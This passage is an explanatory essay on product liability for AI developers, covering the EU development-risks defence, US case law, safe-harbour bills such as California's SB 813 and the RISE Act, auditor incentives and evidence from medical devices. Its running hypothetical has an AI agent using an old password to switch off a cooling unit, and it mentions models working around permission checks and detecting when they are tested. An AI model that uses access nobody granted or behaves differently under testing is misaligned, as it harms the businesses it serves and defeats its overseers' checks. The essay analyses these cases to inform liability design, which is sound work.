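The EU's Court of Justice set out the test for this defence in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain had written its defence in terms of what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", and the Commission complained that this was too lenient. The Court dismissed the complaint, partly because no British judge had applied the wording leniently. But it held that a producer is judged against the most advanced knowledge in existence, provided that knowledge was accessible when the product went on sale. A producer therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance or on having followed industry practice.

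To illustrate the condition about access, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, said that a European producer can be expected to know about an American study in an international English-language journal, but not about research that appeared only in Chinese and never circulated outside its region. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024), points out that machine translation and AI have made it harder to plead ignorance of such research. It would be particularly hard for a frontier developer, whose own product can read Chinese journals.

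The 2024 directive also changes the date used to judge what knowledge was available. Under the 1985 rules, it was the date the product went on sale. Article 11 refers to that date "or" the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, and the recital explaining the defence mentions only the period of control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates.

Suppose a developer releases a model in January, a university publishes a test in March that reveals the misuse of passwords, and the flowers die in June. The defence is still available if the court considers only the state of knowledge in January, but under the recital the developer lost it in March. The recital's approach would give developers a strong reason to keep testing hosted models after release and to read other people's research, although the directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates.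 A company that sells copies for customers to run themselves might argue that its control has ended, but under the directive the ability to supply updates is enough to count as control.

Article 18 lets member states exclude the defence. They can keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by December 9, 2026. A new exclusion must cover specific categories of products, serve a public interest and be proportionate. The state must also wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion. A government could therefore try to exclude the defence for AI agents.

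The Commission's 2022 draft would have abolished this power, but the member states' governments restored it. Izquierdo Grau regards the power as essential for AI but worries that developers will be able to use the defence in some countries but not others. A developer normally tests one model for the whole European market, so an exclusion in a large country such as Germany might change its tests, while one in Luxembourg probably wouldn't.

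### Known risks that nobody can detect

A company may know that some of its products are dangerous without being able to tell which ones. The English High Court faced this problem in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a claim by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors already knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period when the claimants were infected, no test could identify it in a particular bag. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence was unavailable. In his view, it protects producers only from risks that nobody knows about, and once a risk is known, producers who supply the product are liable for any resulting harm.

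Germany's Federal Court of Justice had also rejected the defence in a 1995 case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The bottler could not have found every crack, but everybody in the trade knew that bottles crack. An Amsterdam court, by contrast, accepted the defence in 1999 for blood infected with HIV, because no test could yet detect an infection that recent.

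If a developer knows that its AI agents occasionally misuse access, showing that no test would have predicted a particular misuse might let it escape liability under the Dutch approach, but not under Burton's.

### New Jersey changes its mind

American courts have argued over the same question mainly in cases about missing warnings. In *Beshada v Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos manufacturers said they could not have warned workers about dangers unknown at the time. New Jersey's Supreme Court did not allow this defence. It gave three reasons: manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have known decades earlier, and the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research. The court reasoned that manufacturers will spend more on discovering hazards if they have to pay for the ones they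 miss.

Two years later, the same court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. *Feldman v Lederle Laboratories* (1984) concerned a child whose teeth turned grey after she took an antibiotic in the early 1960s. The court held that a drug company has to warn only of dangers that it knew or should have known about. But it made the company prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available at the time, because the company was better placed to know.

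*Feldman* created something very close to a presumption of knowledge. It is more lenient than the EU rule because "reasonably available" can excuse a company for not knowing about a study that a careful expert might have missed. Most American states now take a broadly similar approach to warnings. Massachusetts judged warnings in hindsight until 1998.

### Catching up and pushing ahead

Supporters of the defence argue that liability can't make a company prevent harm it has no means of foreseeing, and can only raise the product's price or keep it off the market. They add that the defence gives companies a reason to look for possible harms, because a company that has not kept up with the best methods will find it hard to prove that those methods would have missed the harm.

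The main argument against the defence, made in *Beshada*, is that companies have less reason to improve the science if they are liable only for risks that existing science could reveal. Omri Ben-Shahar's *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998) compares liability based on what people knew at the time of sale with liability based on what they have learned since.

Suppose a model has a flaw that no existing test can reveal and that will cause $30 million of harm. A $4 million research project has a 50% chance of producing a test for it, and the developer could then fix the flaw for $3 million. The research would reduce society's expected loss from $30 million to $20.5 million: $4 million for the research, $1.5 million for the possible fix and $15 million for the harm if the research fails.

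With the defence, a developer that skips the research pays nothing, while research costs it $5.5 million on average. It skips the research. If courts judge in hindsight and victims always collect, it pays $30 million without research and $20.5 million with it, so it does the research. (If victims collect less than about 37% of the time, it doesn't.)

Hindsight-based liability can also stop the release. Suppose the release is worth $15 million to the developer before these costs and another $10 million to users. Research followed by release would leave society $4.5 million better off. With the defence, the developer releases the model without the research, leaving society $5 million worse off. Under hindsight-based liability, the developer's expected costs of $20.5 million exceed its $15 million gain, so it withholds the model. This is better for society than releasing it without the research,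 but worse than releasing it after the research.

Research that helps every developer is even harder to encourage. Suppose five developers' systems have the same flaw, and the research costs $20 million instead of $4 million. Under hindsight, the research is worth $13.5 million to each developer, or $67.5 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone. They would have to share the cost, or a government would have to pay.

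The two sides are partly talking about different companies. The defence encourages a developer with poor tests to catch up with the best ones, because the defence fails if a published method would have exposed the flaw. It does little to encourage the developer with the best tests to invent better ones. A small group of frontier AI companies produces much of the testing science, so the objection in *Beshada* applies especially strongly to them, though government institutes, universities and outside testing groups also contribute to the science.

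### The Rosselli study

In 2004 the Fondazione Rosselli, a research institute in Turin, finished a study of the defence for the European Commission. Its final report, *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause* (Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues), favoured keeping it. Under the economic theory used in the report, abolishing the defence would lead to more small improvements and better production processes, but less basic research, less radical innovation and a narrower range of products. The companies and experts consulted for the study mostly expected firms to cut back on innovation.

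The evidence for this is thin. Alaimo and colleagues report that they contacted 291 organisations and experts and heard from 89. Only 24 of the 162 companies and producers' associations replied, compared with 26 of the 32 government bodies. The companies that replied had an interest in keeping the defence, and their predictions about what they would do without it are weak evidence of what they would actually do. The study also did not measure whether the defence made anyone test more.

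A comparison of countries would have been better evidence. At the time, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence for any product, while Spain excluded it for food and medicines, France for blood products and Germany for pharmaceuticals. But Alaimo and colleagues concluded that the Finnish and Luxembourg markets were too small for reliable statistics. A product's liability rules also depend on where it is sold, and most large companies sold the same products across Europe, so no separate group of products was made under Finnish incentives.

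The researchers found no difference in the little they could compare. In slides from the project, Fondazione Rosselli's *Study on the economic impact of development risk clause*, they predicted that companies exporting to these two countries would have to buy extra insurance and raise prices. In the final report, they found that differences between national rules had not led to different insurance rates. They also said in the slides that they knew of no case whose outcome had depended on the absence of the defence.

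Calderini and Cantamessa, in *The Economic Impact of Development Risk Clause*, told a workshop held for the study that courts seemed to interpret the defence so narrowly that it had little practical value to producers. The final report was more favourable. It argued that the defence matters outside court, since companies settle many disputes confidentially, and that it pushes firms to keep up with the latest knowledge. But it accepted that in some crucial cases the defence might give producers too little reason to advance that knowledge, and it suggested compensation funds for victims. It also raised the possibility of a narrower defence that would leave a company liable for an undiscoverable defect if it had assessed the risks carelessly.

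### When unpredictability is no surprise

Izquierdo Grau argues that unpredictability can't count as an unknown risk, because everyone who builds AI agents knows that they sometimes do unexpected things. A recital in the directive supports this view by stating that manufacturers of products that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable. But Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, in a 2020 article that Izquierdo Grau quotes, expected the defence to play a key role for automated vehicles, especially when learning algorithms fail to prevent avoidable accidents.

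Whether an AI developer can use the defence depends largely on how specifically the court describes the defect. If the defect is "the model sometimes misbehaves", it was known long before release, and no developer could ever use the defence. If it is "the model uses an old password to switch off a cooling unit at a weekend when someone asks for a lower electricity bill", the defence would always be available, because nobody had discovered that defect before. Neither extreme is sensible. The broad description would make the defence pointless for AI, although the EU's legislators kept it in a directive that they had rewritten partly to cover AI. With the narrow one, developers would escape liability because their models can fail in so many different ways.

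A court could instead describe the defect as a type of behaviour that a tester could have written down and looked for, such as using access that nobody granted. The developer in the warehouse case would then probably lose in 2026, because other developers can read in Anthropic's system cards about its models working around permission checks, and in OpenAI's about its tests for excessive access. The defence would be much more likely to succeed if a model pursued a wholly new kind of aim and hid it from every known testing method.

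Another difficulty comes from the distinction Duffourc draws, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, between behaviour and fixed conditions. A crack exists in a bottle before the bottle explodes, so it makes sense to debate whether an inspector could have seen it. An agent's tendency to misuse passwords may appear only in certain circumstances, and a tester has to create those circumstances to discover it.

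Discoverability therefore also depends partly on money. At 10 cents a run, a developer would have to spend about $3 million to be fairly sure of seeing a tendency that appears once in 10 million runs. Article 11 doesn't mention cost, so a court could reject the defence if a known method would have revealed the flaw, however expensive the search. A flaw in an AI model will more often be undiscoverable because nobody had thought of the right test, or because the model detected that it was being tested, than because the behaviour was too rare to measure.

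### One laboratory's test

Under *Commission v United Kingdom*, a published test can set the standard for every developer, even if only one laboratory uses it. The Advocate General went further and suggested that a single dissenting opinion about a danger is enough to make the risk foreseeable, since lone scientists sometimes turn out to be right. If courts applied this literally to AI, almost every risk would count as discoverable, because researchers and commentators have warned about nearly every kind of failure. A judge might reasonably require more than a warning, such as a method that another laboratory could follow.

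The rule gives outside researchers some power. If a university publishes a good test for the misuse of passwords, developers that ignore it risk losing the defence. If they host the model, they may lose it even if the test was published after release.

A developer that invents a test, finds a flaw with it and keeps quiet can't honestly claim that the flaw was undiscoverable, and a disclosure order may reveal the results. Its rivals can still use the state-of-the-art defence, because they don't have access to its unpublished research. Publishing the test would take the defence away from them too, so a developer that has already found a flaw has a competitive reason to publish. A developer that hasn't yet looked for flaws, however, may prefer that nobody invents the test.

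If a court orders independent tests on a stored copy of the model, the testers could also check whether methods available before the accident would have found the flaw. Nobody should tell them about the dead flowers before the tests, because they would then think of passwords straight away.

### The defence and the presumptions together

Under Article 10(4), the couple can argue that the model is too complex for them to prove the defect, and then need to show only that a defect is likely. The developer can cite the same complexity to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The developer's task is harder, because it has to prove that discovery was impossible for anyone, including the best-equipped laboratory in the world, throughout the relevant period.

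A developer that tests thoroughly and finds nothing can use its test records as evidence that the model has no defect. If the court finds a defect anyway, the same records suggest that it was very hard to discover. A developer with no records can hire an expert to run tests after the accident, but if those tests find the flaw, they will be evidence of the defect and will usually defeat the state-of-the-art defence as well.

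How much the defence encourages testing depends on who can use it. In the earlier example with three levels of testing, claimants collect 80% of the time under a strong presumption. Suppose the defence defeats 40% of the claims that would otherwise succeed, which lowers their chance to 48%. The developer's total costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| Testing | No defence | Defence for every developer | Defence only after thorough testing |
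| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 48 | 80 |
| Basic | 50 | 34 | 50 |
| Thorough | 41 | 34.6 | 34.6 |

If every developer can use the defence equally, basic testing becomes slightly cheaper than thorough testing, and the defence cancels the effect of the presumption. If only thorough testers can use it, their advantage over basic testers grows from $9 million to $15.4 million. This supports the narrower defence that Alaimo and colleagues suggested. Article 11 as it stands falls between the last two columns. A careless developer can still use the defence by proving that even excellent testing would have found nothing, but it will usually have less evidence of this.

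The Future of Life Institute's model bill is stricter, because following the state of the art does not excuse a developer who did not do all the testing the bill lists. By contrast, some American states presume that a product is safe if it met recognised standards.

In England and Wales, the Law Commission provisionally proposes to keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products, alongside its new presumption of defect. The updates will have to specify the date at which knowledge is assessed, because the 1987 Act uses the time of supply and a hosted model may change every few weeks. Parliament may also want to reconsider the phrase about what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The Court of Justice accepted it in 1997 on the assumption that British judges would read it strictly. A lenient reading would let a frontier developer argue that its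 few competitors had not run the test either.

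## Presumptions and safe harbours that protect compliant developers

A presumption can also favour the developer. A court presumes that a product is safe, or that its maker took care, if the maker met a stated standard. A safe harbour protects a developer that meets its conditions, sometimes with complete immunity. Supporters hope that developers will test more before release so that they qualify.

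### State laws that presume a product safe

Several American states have long had such presumptions for products in general. Makers of approved medicines and medical devices have separate protections. The Colorado wording below is from Justia's *2020 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2020), the Indiana wording is from FindLaw, and the Texas wording is from Casemine's *Tex. Civ. Prac. & Rem. Code § 82.008*.

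| State | What the manufacturer has to establish | What the court then presumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado | The product "conformed to the state of the art, as distinguished from industry standards", or complied with a federal or state code, standard or regulation | The product "was not defective" and its maker or seller "was not negligent" |
| Indiana | The product matched the "generally recognized state of the art", or complied with federal or state codes, standards, regulations or specifications | The same |
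| Texas | The design, formula or labelling complied with mandatory federal safety standards "that governed the product risk that allegedly caused harm" | The maker or seller "is not liable" |

Colorado's legislators first considered making compliance with government standards an absolute defence. According to *The Colorado Product Liability Act of 1977*, a committee reduced this to a rebuttable presumption, and the House added a corresponding presumption that a product is defective if it breaches a government standard.

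A frontier developer couldn't qualify for the Colorado presumption simply by running the same tests as its rivals, because the statute distinguishes the state of the art from industry standards. Indiana's wording is more forgiving because it refers to what is "generally recognized", which does not yet include a test that one laboratory has just published. The Texas presumption cannot apply until the federal government adopts a mandatory safety standard for frontier models. In all three states, a court would first have to treat the model as a product.

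Because the claimant already has to prove that a product is unsafe, a presumption that it is safe matters only if it makes the claimant's task harder. Colorado's presumption does so mildly, by requiring the judge to tell the jury about it, according to the current text on FindLaw. Texas is much stricter. Under FindLaw's *Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code § 82.008*, the claimant has to show that the government's standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented important information.

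In *American Honda v Milburn* (2024), a severely injured woman blamed the design of a Honda minivan's seatbelt. According to the opinion on the Texas Courts site, she alleged, among other things, that Honda had not adequately tested the belt's usability and safety. A jury sided with her, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled for Honda without requiring it to show that its testing was good, because the belt met the federal standard and she had not proved the standard inadequate.

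### How the standard determines the amount of testing

In the earlier example with three levels of testing, a strong presumption against the developer gives claimants an 80% chance of collecting, and the developer tests thoroughly. Suppose a certificate cuts that chance to 20%. The developer's total costs, in millions of dollars, then depend on what the certificate requires:

| Testing | No certificate available | Certificate requires basic testing | Certificate requires thorough testing |
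| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Basic | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Thorough | 41 | 29 | 29 |

If basic testing is enough to earn the certificate, the developer stops there, because thorough testing would cost another $15 million and save it only $6 million in damages. Society's total cost is then $60 million, compared with $45 million if there were no certificate.

If the certificate requires thorough testing, the developer tests as thoroughly as it would have without one, but its total cost falls from $41 million to $29 million. It therefore goes ahead with a release worth $40 million to it, which it would otherwise have withheld.

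Developers that are unlikely to have to pay damages won't seek a demanding certificate. Even if it gave them complete immunity, the extra tests would be worthwhile only if claimants would otherwise win damages more than 30% of the time, the same threshold as under negligence.

When liability is very weak, though, even a certificate that is easy to get can increase testing. If claimants collect 15% of the time, the developer doesn't test at all, but it would run the basic tests in exchange for immunity.

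Lawmakers could also offer two levels of protection. Suppose basic testing cut the claimants' chance of winning from 80% to 50%, and thorough testing cut it to 20%. The developer's total cost would be $35 million with basic testing and $29 million with thorough testing, so it would test thoroughly.

### California's SB 813

California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a safe harbour and lost nearly all of its legal protection on the way to becoming law:

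| Version | What a certificate or audit would do in court |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Defeat claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Create a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Nothing specific |
| September 2026, as signed | Count as relevant evidence |

In the first version, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. The defence depended on whether the model was certified on the day of the injury, and it protected the model's users as well as its developer. If the bakery had noticed its agent trying old passwords a week earlier and done nothing, the flower wholesaler would still have had no claim against it.

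The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warns that businesses would have a reason not to examine a certified model, so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm intentionally. It also predicts that developers would do little beyond the minimum the certificate required, as in the second column of the cost table.

McNerney then agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of care. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), claimants could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This would have protected developers very little, because someone suing for negligence has to bring evidence of carelessness anyway, and someone suing over a defective product doesn't have to prove carelessness.

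The bill stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that its sponsor, Fathom, which hoped to become one of the certifiers, planned a new version with a different type of legal protection. By January 2026 the presumption was gone, and the trade group TechNet objected that the scheme lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A summer version proposed a minimum standard and an advanced one, but legislators dropped both.

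Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. The law takes effect on January 1, but the state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an official verifier.

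Trial lawyers had argued that courts could already consider whether a company followed good standards, and the final law does little more than confirm this. An audit may still help a developer in court, but a claimant can argue that the audit left out an obvious test.

Ohio's H.B. 628 is closer to what Fathom first wanted. According to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), a court would presume a developer not liable if a licensed organisation had verified its model for the risk that caused the injury. To rebut this presumption, the claimant would need clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct, which includes recklessness and misleading the verifier but not ordinary carelessness. The claimant would also have to show that the misconduct caused the injury.

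A developer would also lose the protection if its failure to tell the verifier about newly identified risks caused the injury. But a developer that never looked for risks has none to report, so much depends on how thoroughly the verifier looks for them. The bill went to a committee in February 2026, according to BillTrack50. Elsewhere, Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* orders only a feasibility study of such verifiers, and Connecticut plans a pilot with up to five, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

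### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (U.S. Congress, 2025), would give developers immunity throughout the United States, but only for errors that occur when licensed professionals, such as doctors or engineers, use AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card describes how the developer evaluated the model, how well it performed and what its risks are. The model specification sets out the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and failure modes.

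Immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Developers would have 30 days to update their documents after deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

None of this requires any particular amount of testing. The developer has to describe its evaluations at least as rigorously as its peers do, but it could do so after running very few. If publication alone earned immunity, the developer's only cost in the example would be testing: 0, 10 or 25. Only the exclusion for recklessness would discourage it from choosing 0. The duty to update for a new fault also begins only when the developer discovers it, which gives the developer another reason not to look for faults.

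Sen. Cynthia Lummis denied that the bill would create blanket immunity and stressed that professionals would remain responsible for their advice (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Her reply is reasonable when the customer pays for the harm. A hospital that must compensate patients for a doctor's mistakes has good reason to read model cards and choose a well-tested model, if the cards contain results it can compare, whereas the bakery has no such reason.

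The wholesaler could still sue the developer, because a baker is not a licensed professional under the bill. If the bakery had hired a licensed engineer to run the agent, the developer might have been immune, since the bill does not limit the immunity to claims by clients.

PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as in committee, with no votes. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

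### Breach of safety rules in the EU

Under EU law, by contrast, compliance with safety rules is relevant to whether a product is defective but creates no presumption in the developer's favour. A product is presumed defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement, under Article 10(2)(b) of the Product Liability Directive.

Reducing claimants' chance of collecting from developers that meet a requirement can affect testing as strongly as a certificate. Suppose claimants collect 25% of the time from a developer that meets the requirement and 80% of the time from one that doesn't. If the requirement is thorough testing, the developer's testing costs and expected damages total $80 million with no testing, $50 million with basic testing and $30 million with thorough testing, so it tests thoroughly.

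The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are the obvious candidates. They include testing a system before it goes on the market, against measures and thresholds the developer has set in advance. But the EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys.

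For nearly a year after the new liability rules begin on December 9, 2026, claimants will be able to use a presumption based on breach, but the testing duties most suited to it will not yet apply. The gap will last longer for systems already on the market when those duties begin, which are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption gives developers a reason to release systems before the duties begin.

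Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the largest models, have had to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

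A court would have to decide whether these duties count as product safety requirements and whether they were meant to prevent the damage in question. Systemic risks are large-scale, so the couple with $5,000 of ruined wedding flowers would probably fail on the second point. A patient injured when a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers would have a better argument. All developers of general-purpose models also have to document their tests, with some exceptions for open-source models, but the documents are mainly for regulators and companies that build on the models. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself a breach.

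### When to combine liability with regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation on four points. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and it saves administrative costs because courts get involved only after harm. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, or when victims often wouldn't sue. Frontier AI has some features that suit liability and others that suit regulation, which favours using both. Developers know their models best, but many victims may never learn what harmed them, and a very large accident could exceed any company's assets.

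Shavell argued that compliance with regulation should not automatically protect a company from liability. A regulator sets requirements without knowing everything about each company, so some companies should do more than the rules require. If compliance protected them, they would have no reason to do so.

Using the earlier figures, suppose claimants collect 30% of the time. A developer with twice the usual number of users, and so twice the harm, tests thoroughly. One with half the usual number doesn't test at all. If a rule required basic testing from everyone, the small developer would start doing it and the large one would still test thoroughly. If meeting the rule also gave immunity, the large developer would do only basic testing. It would save $15 million on tests, and its model would cause another $60 million of harm.

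Regulation can also miss whole categories of harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Even if such tests covered the misuse of passwords, they would probably not cover most ordinary commercial losses, so liability would still have to encourage testing for those.

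### Where a testing standard could come from

In the United States, a safe harbour could draw its standards from the White House Accord, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and it calls for internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It also includes protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

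*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

A voluntary standard can matter in a negligence case. If the January standards require access controls and the developer skipped them, the wholesaler's lawyer will have a much easier case. The companies therefore have a reason to keep the standards vague.

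The standards might also help developers. Indiana's presumption covers standards the federal government has "approved", and the statute doesn't require them to be mandatory. If the government formally approves the minimum controls, a developer could argue that meeting them earns the presumption, whether or not those controls include much testing.

The Illinois legislature passed a firmer bill, which requires large frontier developers to have annual outside audits. The Assembly committee reported in July that the governor intended to sign it. The audits check whether a developer has complied with the law. Compliance largely means following the developer's own published safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass.

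In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) makes recommendations on both pre-release evidence and liability. The two complement each other because, if developers have to produce evidence before release, a court can see what they knew at the time, and neither side can tailor the tests to the lawsuit.

### Weak certifiers and frozen standards

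Certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to be lenient with them. The Judiciary Committee's analyst raised this objection to SB 813. Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells AI audits, raises a similar objection to the Accord in *Schellman CEO*, asking who audits the auditors. Industry groups opposing another California bill called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent".

A certificate that requires thorough testing can still encourage it even if the auditor sometimes passes developers that did only basic tests. In the example, thorough testing remains the cheaper choice as long as the auditor wrongly passes such developers less than 70% of the time. The incentive is weaker if developers can try several auditors. If a developer can try three, and each has an independent 40% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance that at least one does is 78%. That is above the 70% threshold,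 so the developer does only basic tests.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

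Anthropic has suggested pooled funding for AI evaluators, which would copy part of this approach. California's new law lets companies pay their verifiers directly, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Rechecking an audit would be harder for AI than for smoke, because a second auditor can rerun a test but may disagree with the first about which tests matter.

Standards can also go out of date. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned against setting expectations too early about what the rules should be and who should certify compliance. Fathom replied that independent verifiers can adapt faster than fixed regulation, and the signed law requires the state to review its criteria regularly. The first version of SB 813 also let the attorney general remove a certifier whose methods had become obsolete.

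Colorado's wording avoids the problem because the state of the art advances without any action by the legislature. But a developer can't be sure before release that it has met such a standard, and much of the appeal of a safe harbour is certainty. Certificates that expire would be a compromise. The first version of SB 813 would have made certifiers specify how long a certificate lasted and which updates required a new one. For a model that changes every few weeks, the rule on updates would matter more than the expiry date.

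## Evidence from medical devices

Economic models can't settle whether liability makes companies test more, because the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows in advance. Medical devices offer some evidence. American device makers face mass lawsuits, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects data on new devices and on the injuries they cause. Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard Business School have used this data and patents in four studies, which journals published between 2017 and 2026.

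None of the four measures counts the tests a company ran before selling a device. Patents show what companies invented, and a company could double its testing without filing another one. Applications to the FDA show what companies wanted to sell, and injury reports show some of what went wrong.

The FDA also decides much of the testing. Makers of the riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators, need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. For most moderately risky devices, makers only have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Liability can lead makers to test more than the FDA requires, but it can change their testing less than it could at a frontier AI developer, which chooses most of its own tests.

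### Suppliers that stopped selling

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons liked its implant at first, but many implants later broke up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but defending the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

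DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants after a wave of lawsuits. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same after similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on implant makers. They sorted 46,645 American device patents from 1985 to 1995 into narrow technical categories and compared implant categories with the rest before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They excluded jaw and breast implants, whose makers had separate problems. After 1990, the average implant category produced about 0.98 patents a year, 36% fewer than the 1.54 it would have produced if it had kept pace with other devices. Applications to the FDA for new high-risk implants fell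 by about half on their preferred estimate.

The loss of suppliers was probably an important cause of the fall in implant patents, though Galasso and Luo accept that it may not have been the only one. Two other possible causes were implant makers' fear of being sued themselves and a loss of interest among patients. To check these, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which faced the same American patients and courts but could buy more easily from foreign suppliers. The American companies' implant patents fell significantly further. The number of implant operations didn't fall measurably, which is further evidence against a loss of interest among patients.

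The number of new patents on the polymers themselves didn't fall, even at DuPont. Implants made up a tiny share of the suppliers' sales, so losing that market hardly affected the value of a better polymer. The companies that faced the lawsuits kept inventing, and most of the harm fell on their customers.

It is harder to say whether patients were worse off. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion or more a year, but that figure doesn't fully account for the injuries some of those devices would have caused.

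In August 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects companies that supply materials and components for implants, provided they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and what they supply isn't defective. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss the case early, which matters a lot because winning a case can cost a supplier $40 million. In the Act's first 18 years, suppliers invoked it in five cases and succeeded in all of them.

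Implant patenting caught up with patenting of other devices four or five years after the Act. It never rose above its old level relative to them, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed. The Act may not have caused all of the recovery, because implant makers had also found other materials and promised to cover their suppliers' legal costs.

### When an AI developer is the supplier

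Like DuPont, a frontier developer that sells access to its model supplies a general-purpose input to thousands of businesses, many of them small, and has far more money than most of them. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw as DuPont did, because harm is hard to predict and small companies may go bankrupt when they face claims.

Suppose a start-up builds an app that recommends insulin doses and pays an AI developer $50,000 a year for the underlying model. If a wave of lawsuits would cost $40 million to defend, the developer can expect to lose money on this customer once the annual chance of such a wave exceeds 1 in 800, even if it would win every case. Testing the model on insulin doses might reduce that chance, but it is cheaper to withhold the model from this type of customer by banning medical dosing in the terms of use.

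Under the EU's new product liability rules, the developer could have to pay an injured patient's whole claim if the start-up had no money. As the maker of a component, it can avoid liability only by proving a defence, for example that the defect came from the app's design or the start-up's instructions.

The comparison with DuPont is weaker in other respects:

| | DuPont and implants | A frontier developer and its business customers |
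| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes wrong | The implant fails, though the polymer meets its specification | The model's own behaviour may be the fault |
| Knowledge of the use | Little, since the implant maker designs and tests the device | Potentially a lot, if the developer hosts the model and monitors requests |
| Pricing the risk | Difficult, because customers can buy through wholesalers or from each other | Easier, because each customer has an account |
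| Fixing a fault | Surgery on each patient | An update, if the developer hosts the model |

These differences make testing a more realistic response for an AI developer than it was for DuPont. Developers are most likely to withdraw from small markets with serious risks. A developer would be unlikely to stop selling its model for office work because of liability for minor harms, but it could stop the model from answering questions about insulin doses and lose little revenue.

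The 1998 Act would be a poor model for AI liability law. It protects suppliers that do not help test the finished product, which is sensible for a polymer company with no expertise in jaw implants. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason not to test their models inside customers' apps, where many failures first appear. It would also leave some victims able to sue only a bankrupt start-up, as Vitek's patients would have been if they could not have sued DuPont.

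### Lawsuits against device makers

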